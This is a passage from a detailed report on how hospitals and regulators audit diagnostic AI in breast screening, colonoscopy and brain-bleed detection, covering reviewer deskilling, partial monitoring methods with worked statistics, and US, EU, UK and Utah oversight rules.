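The arbitrators had some excuse for dismissing these flags, because many of the AI's marks were in the wrong place. They could also consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an area that hasn't changed for years is usually harmless. A reviewer could show which of the 80 dismissed flags should count as correct only by comparing the marks with the later diagnoses.

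Expert review is therefore most useful for finding mistakes that people can see, such as an obvious tumour that the AI missed. If the AI improves, it will make fewer of these mistakes, and the reviewers will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it.

### Deference to the AI

Reviewers might also make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Experienced readers have shown little sign of it when the AI flags a case. In the GEMINI study, the AI flagged 1,345 women whom human readers had not recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that senior readers recalled only 55 of them and found 11 cancers. They reviewed about 90% of the flagged cases in no more time than a routine reading takes. In the arbitration study, one of the two centres sent every recall to arbitration.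 There, about 25% of the healthy women flagged by a human reader or the AI were still recalled, compared with 30% when both readers were human.

But all these readers were judging flags, which gave them something specific to inspect and reject. An auditor looking for missed cancers has to search images the AI has cleared, and deference to the AI could be a bigger problem there. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which people who expected AI support detected significantly less on mammograms. A partial remedy is to hide the AI's result until the reviewer has recorded their own assessment, as Moshina and colleagues did.

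### Does skill fade when AI does the work?

Hiding the AI's opinion helps only if the reviewer can still read well without it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

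In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

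| Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such an AI.

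But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. That would help explain why detection was lower than before even with the AI switched on, although a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset would have the same effect.

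A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

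Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The confidence interval in their trial also leaves open a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving with practice over that time.

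AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues. They have since replied to critics that they meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the matter.

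In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one task less may put the effort into other tasks, and that this shift isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. These measures would suit hospitals where doctors still do the work, but not a country that had stopped training readers. None of these studies tested people who had gone years without practice. Rules that require human oversight can't give reviewers skills they lack.

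Experienced reviewers may disagree less often, though the evidence is limited. At a clinic for women with symptoms in Tayside, Scotland, two people read every mammogram. Each pair's readings were compared, and they disagreed on 0.8% of examinations in 2015–16, when the team was experienced, and 2.5% in 2020–21, when more of the readers were inexperienced. The pandemic and other changes in those years may have contributed to the increase.

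A loss of skill would also distort comparisons between AI and people. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced the AI. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with the AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures would suggest a benefit of 2.9 percentage points.

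## Can partial checks make up for late or missing outcomes?

If expert readers are scarce and their skills may fade, a hospital needs ways to check its AI that take less expert time. Several methods fall between re-reading every case and waiting years for outcomes.

| Method | What experts still have to do | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Investigate alarms | Wrong answers with a normal mix of scores |
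| Agreement between models | Label thousands of scans to build the system, then check doubtful cases | Errors the models share |
| Labels from reports | Write a report on every case and check some of the labels | Errors the radiologist makes too |
| Sampled and enriched review | Re-read hundreds or thousands of cases | Missed disease in cases the AI scored low |
| Prediction-powered inference | Re-read a few hundred cases | Rare errors |
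| Known test cases | Assemble and renew the test set | Faults on cases unlike those in the set |

People have little experience with most partial checks. In the interviews behind *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did not monitor their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found limited direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI in live use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies from many fields and found a similar gap, with many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic conditions.

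### Score distributions

An AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 should give each score about as often from month to month, as long as the mix of women, the machines and the software stay the same. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 36,581 records from four US centres. The researchers counted how many examinations received each score and compared the ten counts with a reference from tests done before the centres started using the AI. Each reference matched the centre's software version, type of image and make of X-ray machine.

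The researchers measured the correlation between the two sets of counts, which is 1 when both have exactly the same shape. Over the whole period, the four centres had correlations between 0.975 and 0.998. When they deliberately used mismatched references, such as one for another make of machine, the correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.83. The researchers proposed an alarm limit of 0.95. A check like this would probably have caught the upgrade in Aberdeen that roughly tripled the AI's recall rate.

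The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. All four researchers worked for the AI's maker, and they chose the limit after seeing the data. At one centre, the monthly correlation fell as low as 0.923, which would have triggered an alarm under their rule, even though they concluded that the AI was behaving as expected there. The mismatches were also artificial, so the study doesn't show how the method would handle a real malfunction.

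Correlation can also hide a dangerous change. In this invented example, a fault turns half of all scores from 8 to 10 into 1s.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| With the fault | 34% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

The correlation is still 0.997. Aguilar and colleagues recognise that a shift from high scores to low ones is especially dangerous, and they add a second measure that reflects how far the scores have moved, but they give no alarm limit for it. A chart of the share of examinations scoring 8 or more would work better here. That share falls from 8% to 4%, and about 550 examinations before the fault and 550 after it would usually be enough to detect the drop.

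Score monitoring takes almost no expert time because it doesn't check whether the AI's answers are right. A chart of scores can't show whether the women with high scores are the ones with cancer. If the AI swapped the scores of women with cancer and healthy women, all ten counts would stay the same, as would the recall rate.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to give the same images to several AIs and look for disagreement. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a Stanford University system that checks software for detecting bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other AIs read each scan, and the system reports how many of them agree with the detector. The system needs only the detector's final answer, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose workings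 are secret.

The researchers tested it with a commercial detector on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement among the six AIs was therefore a useful warning, and it accompanied 454 of the detector's 592 errors. In the other 138, all six gave the same wrong answer, and 117 of these errors were missed bleeds. A doctor who relied on the agreement would have been especially confident that these patients had no bleed.

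The detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 40%, and the other five models all missed the same 117 of those. If each of the five had also missed 40%, but independently of the others, all five would have missed only about 1% of the 532, or around five. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which are hard for any model to classify. Models may also share errors because they learned from the same examples. The five models learned from a public dataset, and the researchers don't know whether the detector's maker used it too.

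Equipment can also cause errors in several products at once. In Aberdeen and London, two companies' AIs flagged too many women who were X-rayed on the same model of machine, so comparing the AIs with each other might not have revealed the problem.

For scans that the detector had cleared, the researchers decided to warn the radiologist only if all five models disagreed. When 5% of patients had a bleed, acting on these warnings would have improved accuracy by about 0.4% but led to needless checks on about 1.4% of scans. Fang and colleagues think the gain doesn't justify the extra checks, because frequent false alarms waste radiologists' time and damage their trust in the system. But radiologists would make only three or four needless checks for each missed bleed they found. If they re-read cleared scans at random, they would make about 49, because only about 2% of those scans contained a missed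 bleed. The warnings could therefore be a good way to choose cases for an audit, even if they are too distracting during ordinary work.

The experts do most of their work at the beginning. The five models learned from 18,370 labelled scans, although the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000. Every new task needs its own labelled set. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the monitoring system's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital would have to check that system too.

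### Labels from radiologists' reports

Where radiologists still read every scan, their reports already contain an expert opinion on each case. A language model can use the report to label the scan "bleed" or "no bleed", and software can compare that label with the imaging AI's answer. The American College of Radiology (ACR) uses this method in Assess-AI, its registry for monitoring imaging AI, and calls the label a "surrogate ground truth". According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, hospitals can review the cases where the AI and the report disagree.

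Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, checked a bleed detector on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals by using nine language models to label whether each report's summary described a bleed. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the summaries, including every one where the joint label from eight of the models disagreed with the detector. They found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to label, for example because they contained only a note that nothing had changed. On the rest, the best model recognised 85% of the reported bleeds and correctly labelled 72% of the reports without one. These were mostly difficult cases, so its accuracy on ordinary reports should be higher. One common error was to label a scalp bruise as bleeding inside the skull.

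Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the results when a disease is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect AI and 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had the disease. If the language model labelled all the sick patients correctly but also labelled 10% of the 9,000 healthy ones as sick, the labels would show 1,900 sick patients. The AI would have flagged only the 1,000 who were actually sick, so its sensitivity would appear to be 53% instead of 100%. If only 1 in 100 patients had the disease, mislabelling just 1% of the healthy patients would make the AI's sensitivity appear to be 50%.

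Expert checks can find such errors, but only in the cases the experts review. Flanders and colleagues describe an earlier study of 332,809 head scans, in which experts reviewed 200 scans that the detector had flagged. The language model had overlooked a bleed in only one of the 200 reports. That is reassuring about the labels, but a sample of only flagged scans can't show how many bleeds the detector missed.

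The labels may also not be independent of the detector, because radiologists in the 14 hospitals could see its answer when they wrote their reports. Suppose a detector misses 100 bleeds, and radiologists working independently would find 90 of them. If seeing the detector's answer makes them less careful and they find only 60, the labels will show 60 missed bleeds instead of 90, and the detector will seem to have improved even though it still misses 100.

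Once an AI reads X-rays alone, there are no new human reports to label. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that no one can then audit disagreements between readers. It adds that hospitals can't rely on staff to report the AI's mistakes instead, because so few people report problems with medical devices.

Checking the labels takes little time compared with re-reading every scan. When Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) evaluated another bleed detector, three trainee doctors labelled 500 of the 52,719 examinations by hand. But the method depends on radiologists reading and reporting all the others, so it saves auditors' time without reducing the need for radiologists.

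### Reviewing the likeliest errors

A hospital whose AI reads cases alone could still ask experts to check some of them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. But random samples contain few missed cases, so a hospital may prefer enriched review, in which experts concentrate on cases that are likely to contain errors. If the AI gives scores, an obvious choice is the cases that scored just below its threshold.

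In the earlier example, an AI reading alone flagged 500 of 10,000 women and cleared 9,500. Suppose experts divide the cleared women into the 500 with the highest scores and the other 9,000. They re-read the scans of 200 women chosen at random from the first group and 90 from the second, and find four missed cancers among the 200 and none among the 90.

Four in 290 is 1.4%, which would mean about 131 missed cancers among all 9,500 women. That is far too high, because most of the reviewed cases came from the riskiest group. The auditor has to weight each finding by the number of women it represents:

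estimated misses = (*N*₁ ÷ *n*₁) × *m*₁ + (*N*₂ ÷ *n*₂) × *m*₂

Here *N* is the number of women in a group, *n* is the number of cases reviewed and *m* is the number of misses found. Each high-scoring case represents 2.5 women, and each of the others represents 100:

(500 ÷ 200) × 4 + (9,000 ÷ 90) × 0 = 10

If there are ten misses, all in the high-scoring group, 290 cases chosen at random from all the cleared women would contain only 0.3 of them on average. Enriched review is therefore a very efficient way to find errors, but it is less good at counting them. The four misses found are consistent with anywhere from 4 to about 22 in the high-scoring group. The experts found no misses in the other group, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 90, or about 300 missed cancers. A single miss there would have raised the overall estimate from 10 to 110.

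Outcome records can narrow this range. The AI caught 60 of the 70 known cancers, so 300 more misses would bring the total to about 370 in 10,000 women. That is roughly three times the number England finds at screening and before the next one, so the service can safely rule it out. But 30 hidden cancers would be hard to notice in the records, and they would lower the AI's sensitivity from 86% to 60% (60 of 100). To rule out more than about ten misses among the 9,000 women, experts would have to re-read about 2,700 cases and find no missed cancers. At 5,000 readings a year, that would take one person more than six months.

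The AI's own score is also a poor guide to its confident errors. An AI with the blind spot for breast implants described earlier might give women with implants very low scores, and a random sample of 90 from the low-scoring group would include about one of them. An auditor could instead choose cases by breast density, recorded implants or a second product's opinion. Dolin and colleagues discuss methods that prioritise cases on which several models disagree, but these would still miss errors that the models share. The weighting formula works with any of these rules, provided that every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

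### Combining expert and machine labels

Enriched review uses a machine's output to choose which cases experts see. In prediction-powered inference, a machine labels every case, and experts label a random sample to measure how far off the machine's labels are.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its brain-bleed detector was wrong on 20,000 scans. Language models label all of them from the reports, and these labels imply an error rate of 6%. Radiologists then examine 500 randomly chosen scans themselves. In this sample, the machine labels imply 35 errors (7%), but the radiologists find 25 (5%). The machine labels overstate the error rate by two percentage points, so the hospital subtracts two points from the overall figure:

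error rate = 6% + (5% − 7%) = 4%

The radiologists' sample alone would have given an error rate of 5%. The machine labels imply a rate of 7% in that sample and 6% overall, so the sample happened to contain more errors than usual.

Adding machine labels to the radiologists' labels makes the estimate of the detector's error rate more precise if the machine labels are good. Suppose the radiologists and the machine labels disagree about whether the detector was wrong on 14 of the 500 scans. The 95% confidence interval is then about 2.5% to 5.5%, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% from the radiologists' labels alone. Without the machine labels, radiologists would have to read about 820 scans to get an equally precise estimate, about 320 more.

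With about 25 disagreements, the gain disappears, because the correction is as uncertain as the radiologists' own estimate. Refined versions give poor machine labels less weight. The correction can work with inaccurate machine labels, but the expert sample has to be random and recent. If radiologists change how they write reports, last year's correction may no longer apply. Dolin and colleagues warn that other substitutes for the real answer, such as billing codes or 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones, may also become less reliable over time.

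The method helps least with rare errors, such as missed cancers. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 cleared women have a missed cancer, and a second AI flags 10 in every 1,000, including both of those. The eight false alarms add so much noise that the basic method is much less precise than expert reading alone. Even the best weighting would reduce the number of expert readings needed by only about a fifth. A random sample of 500 women would contain just one missed cancer on average. It would be more sensible for experts to re-read the scans of everyone the second AI flags, plus a random sample of the rest in case it has missed some cancers too.

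### Known cases in the workflow

A hospital can also test its AI on cases where it already knows the answer. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes repeating a product's original tests, often at first and then less often if its answers stay stable. Hospitals would not need to see the product's code or give its maker access to patients' data.

Such a test can be quick. Suppose the AI normally catches 75% of cancers, and the hospital tests it on 100 known cancers, with an alarm if it catches 67 or fewer. The alarm would go off about 4% of the time if the AI were performing normally, and about 94% of the time if it had fallen to catching 60% of cancers. In ordinary screening, an English hospital would have to screen about 11,000 women to find 100 cancers.

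If the hospital mixes known cases with patients' images, they can test the network, image processing and settings as well as the AI software. Where humans still check some of the AI's work, known cases also show whether the reviewers notice its mistakes. Staff must not know which cases are tests, but the hospital has to remove them before anyone sends a letter or books a biopsy. There appears to be little published evidence on doing this with medical AI, so it is unclear how difficult it would be in practice.

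Retesting an AI on old images can't reveal a problem with new equipment. In Aberdeen, mammograms taken before the machines were upgraded would have received the same scores from the AI afterwards, so the test would have found nothing wrong. It would have needed images of known cancers taken on the upgraded machines, but there were few of these.

A test set also contains only cancers that somebody has found. Adding interval cancers makes the test harder, but the hospital has to wait for them to appear. The AI's maker must not see the cases, or it could train the next version to recognise them. Preparing the set takes relatively little expert time because biopsies have already shown who had cancer. Radiologists mainly need to mark where each cancer is and add new cases when patients or machines change.

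### What should trigger a closer look?

Dolin and colleagues suggest using cheap checks to decide when to run expensive ones. The hospital first tests whether its patients or images have changed, which it can do without knowing anyone's diagnosis. If they have, it collects expert labels or outcomes to test whether the AI has become less accurate. If accuracy has fallen, it looks for the patients most affected and focuses further labelling on them.

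This scheme would save expert time, but a check of the patients and images would miss a faulty software update, which changes the AI's answers while its inputs stay the same. A hospital that adopted it should also rerun its known cases after every update. It should have experts review a small sample even when no alarm has gone off, since a change too subtle for the first test could still matter to patients.

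The hospital also has to decide what counts as worse. Dolin and colleagues describe one test for a drop larger than the hospital can tolerate and another that compares the AI with a fixed minimum. If the hospital tolerates a drop of five percentage points but compares each version only with the one before, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 76%, 72% and 68% over three updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum of 75% would rule out the second update. But a minimum alone would let an excellent AI get much worse before anyone had to act, so it makes sense to use both tests and always compare new versions with the original.

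Average accuracy can also stay the same while the errors shift from one group of patients to another. Dolin and colleagues propose marking each labelled case as right or wrong, then testing whether the errors now fall on different kinds of patients. For example, an AI might once have made 50 errors spread across 1,000 women, but now make 30 of its 50 errors among the 100 women with very dense breasts. Its accuracy would still be 95%, but it would be wrong about 30% of the women with very dense breasts. The test needs expert labels or outcomes from both before and after the change, so a hospital that starts collecting them only after an alarm will have no earlier ones for comparison.

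## What do regulators and health services require?

Collecting labels and outcomes before anything has gone wrong costs money, so hospitals and manufacturers are more likely to do it if they are required to. Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus*, an article for the drug industry, that the UK, the EU and the US each shifted oversight of medical AI during 2026 from the approval process towards real-world use. Harvey adds that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it. None of the three has settled how much oversight should depend on outcomes and how much on expert review.

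### United States: questions, but no new rules yet

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical AI products can be sold in the US. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), more than 96% of these products reach the market through a route called 510(k), under which the manufacturer shows that its product is similar enough to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

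In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI products mainly on past cases or fixed test sets, which can't predict how the software will behave as patients and practice change. It asked hospitals and companies what they measure after a product goes into use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. The request was for discussion only and proposed no rule.

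On 18 November 2026, almost a year after the deadline for replies, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI announced that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value.

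ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. The network collects incidents that somebody has noticed, while the FDA project is meant to measure how products perform over time. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human review protects patients much. If a clinician glances at each X-ray that an AI has read, the hospital still doesn't know how often that clinician would catch a serious error.

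### How many products have outcome evidence?

Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Had a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

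A prospective trial follows patients from the start instead of relying on old records. Patient-centred outcomes include deaths, illness and readmissions to hospital.

The search probably missed some trials because it covered only one trial registry and one database of medical papers. The publication count also looks too low to include every accuracy study. Of the 691 AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 272 had at least one associated peer-reviewed paper. Some products, such as software that measures an organ on a scan, hardly need a trial that measures deaths. But even if Lunde found only one trial in ten, three-quarters of the devices would still have none.

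An auditor can learn from a trial how many missed cancers to expect, but most products have no such trial. The lack of trials therefore matters for monitoring as well as for approval.

### Why a missed diagnosis seldom becomes a report

Regulators also learn about faults from adverse event reports. By November 2024, the FDA's database held 489 reports about 36 of those 691 devices. They described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices a total of 113 times, mostly because of software problems such as lost images or wrong doses. Going by the published examples, only two of the 40 were recalled for failing to detect disease, and one of those was a laboratory test with weak chemicals.

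The reports do reveal some faults. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with reports and only 4% of the others. But 95% of the devices had no reports, and a lack of reports is poor evidence that a diagnostic AI works.

Suppose an AI reads a mammogram alone and misses a visible tumour. Eighteen months later the woman finds a lump, and a different hospital diagnoses cancer. Before anyone can report the AI, someone must retrieve the earlier mammogram, see the tumour on it, find the AI's result and decide that the software was at fault. Manufacturers must report the adverse events they know about, but reporting by doctors is voluntary. If staff look back at half of such cases, find the AI's result in half of those and report one in ten of the cases where they find it, 100 missed cancers that were visible on the mammogram will produce two or three reports.

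A missed cancer may not count as a malfunction, because an AI with a sensitivity of 75% misses one cancer in four when it is working normally. An auditor can't tell whether the AI has got worse without knowing how many women were screened, and incident reports don't include that number. Twenty missed cancers would be far more worrying among 1,000 women than among a million.

The American Hospital Association points out that the FDA's reporting form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It suggests adding fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients. These fields would help someone who already suspects a fault, but they wouldn't prompt anyone to re-examine an old mammogram. England's screening programme handles this better because it reviews each interval cancer (one diagnosed between routine screenings), whether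 or not anybody complains.

### European Union: two separate duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI in most medical devices that need outside approval as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires manufacturers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a product's performance throughout its life.

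A manufacturer must meet both duties, so excellent outcome data would not excuse a mammography AI that nobody could override. But a service could comply with both articles and still do very little of either kind of audit described here, because Article 14 doesn't require a radiologist to re-read every case, or even a sample, and Article 72 doesn't require anyone to count interval cancers.

Full replacement would be harder to reconcile with Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A country that had stopped training mammogram readers might have nobody who qualified. It could argue that a statistician with the power to switch off the software was competent enough, and the article's wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

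None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Under the Act as passed, they would start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the group to which these articles apply directly. The EU's older medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, so a delay affects human oversight more than monitoring.

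### United Kingdom: general rules and a very large trial

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow stricter surveillance rules, which include a written plan and a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents. The 15 days begin when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so the limit does not speed up the discovery of a missed cancer.

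The MHRA is still working on rules for newer kinds of AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed their plans for regulating generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

In breast screening, the health service is asking for much more evidence than the regulator does. The EDITH trial, which has £10 million of public funding, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that the NHS will change its screening process only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will be invited. The trial's official page, the University of Warwick's *EDITH*, lists a planned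 sample of 660,000 women at 30 centres.

According to the ISRCTN registry, each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random. Each clinic day will also be randomly assigned to double reading, AI as the second reader or AI triage. On triage days, one human reads mammograms with a low AI score and two read those with a high score. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

All women at these centres take part unless they opt out, which should make the groups more representative than volunteers would be. Some mammograms are unsuitable for the AI, for example because the woman has breast implants. Two humans read these regardless of the day, but the researchers still count the woman in that day's group. This is a fair test of the whole service, and it depends on having human readers for the cases the software can't handle.

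The next table gives the main measures.

| Measure | Standard set in advance | When results are due |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | At least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women counts as meaningful | End of the four-year trial |
| Recall rate | No more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women | End of the four-year trial |
| Interval cancer rate | None in the registry entry | After a second screening or more than three years' follow-up |
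| Cancers found at the next screening | None in the registry entry | After the second screening |

The researchers will also record the size, type and grade of the cancers, the readers' workload, and results by age, ethnicity, income and breast density.

The recall limit is demanding, since MASAI's AI group had about 2 more recalls per 1,000 women than its double-reading group, which would put it right at the limit. The detection standard is easier to misread. One more cancer per 1,000 women would mean about 220 more cancers detected in each AI group, but the first analysis won't show how many were overdiagnosed and how many were cancers that screening would otherwise have missed.

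Interval cancers will help answer that, but much later. ISRCTN lists 30 November 2028 as the last day of enrolment, so the last women could have interval cancers until late 2031. The trial is due to end in July 2029, so the NHS will have to choose between waiting at least two more years and deciding on detection and recall alone. Recruitment was supposed to start in May 2026, so all these dates may slip.

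The trial should eventually have enough interval cancers to compare the groups. With about 220,000 women in each group and 3 interval cancers per 1,000, each group would have about 660. By the formula used earlier, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 16%, which is much smaller than the rise MASAI could detect. The trial will provide less evidence about individual products. If five products shared the centres equally, each would have about 44,000 women per group, and only a rise of nearly 40% would be likely to show. Near the end of the trial, the researchers plan a separate accuracy study that will run the competing products on the trial's mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

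EDITH can't show that outcomes could replace expert review, because humans will still read every image. It could still greatly improve outcome tracking if it produces the monitoring method it is meant to develop. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Utah: withdrawing expert review in stages

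The US state of Utah has gone further, but for a much less dangerous disease. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the AI to mild acne and to an approved list of creams and other skin treatments.

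ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a pilot of AI prescribing with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it takes effect. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case in which the patient had a side effect or the AI passed the case to a human.

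The rule of three gives the highest error rate that would still be plausible if the reviewers found no serious errors at all.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 400 more | 0.75%, or 0.6% for all 500 together |
| 10% sample | 100 for every 1,000 patients | 3% for each 1,000 patients |

The limit of 0.6% is fairly reassuring for acne creams, but it applies only to the software and the patients in the first two stages. If an update then made the AI wrong in 1% of cases, it would make about ten errors among the next 1,000 patients, and there would be about a one in three chance that the 10% sample contained none of them. Reviewing every side effect should catch some of the errors the sample missed, but it wouldn't catch a patient who had a different skin disease, got a useless cream and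 never complained.

To move to the next stage, the AI has to agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve the move in writing. The AI could disagree with the physicians on five of the first 100 patients and still meet the 95% requirement, although its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. The absence of serious adverse events can't rule out rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients.

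These are reasonable risks for mild acne. Side effects usually appear soon, patients can see whether their skin has improved, and they can message a physician at any time. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, which gives some of these outcomes time to appear before review is cut back. The pilot therefore can't reach the third stage before the last days of December 2026, and nobody yet knows how well the reduced review works.

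The same schedule would not work for mammograms. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the service recalled 4%. An AI that never recalled anyone would agree with that service 96% of the time and meet the 95% target. About six of the first 500 women would have cancer, and hardly any of the missed cancers would cause symptoms within eight weeks, so the AI would probably pass the safety condition too. A schedule for screening would have to set targets for the AI's performance on women with cancer, which requires far more patients or a test set of known cases.

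Utah has already had to tighten one such schedule. Doctronic, another company, runs a pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians were originally supposed to stop checking renewals in advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If there were five equally common groups, the old rule would have let physicians stop after about 50 prescriptions in each, which is only enough to put an upper limit of 6% on the serious error rate. The new rule lowers that limit to 1.2% for each group.

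In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state says it now presents new proposals to a working group of the board.

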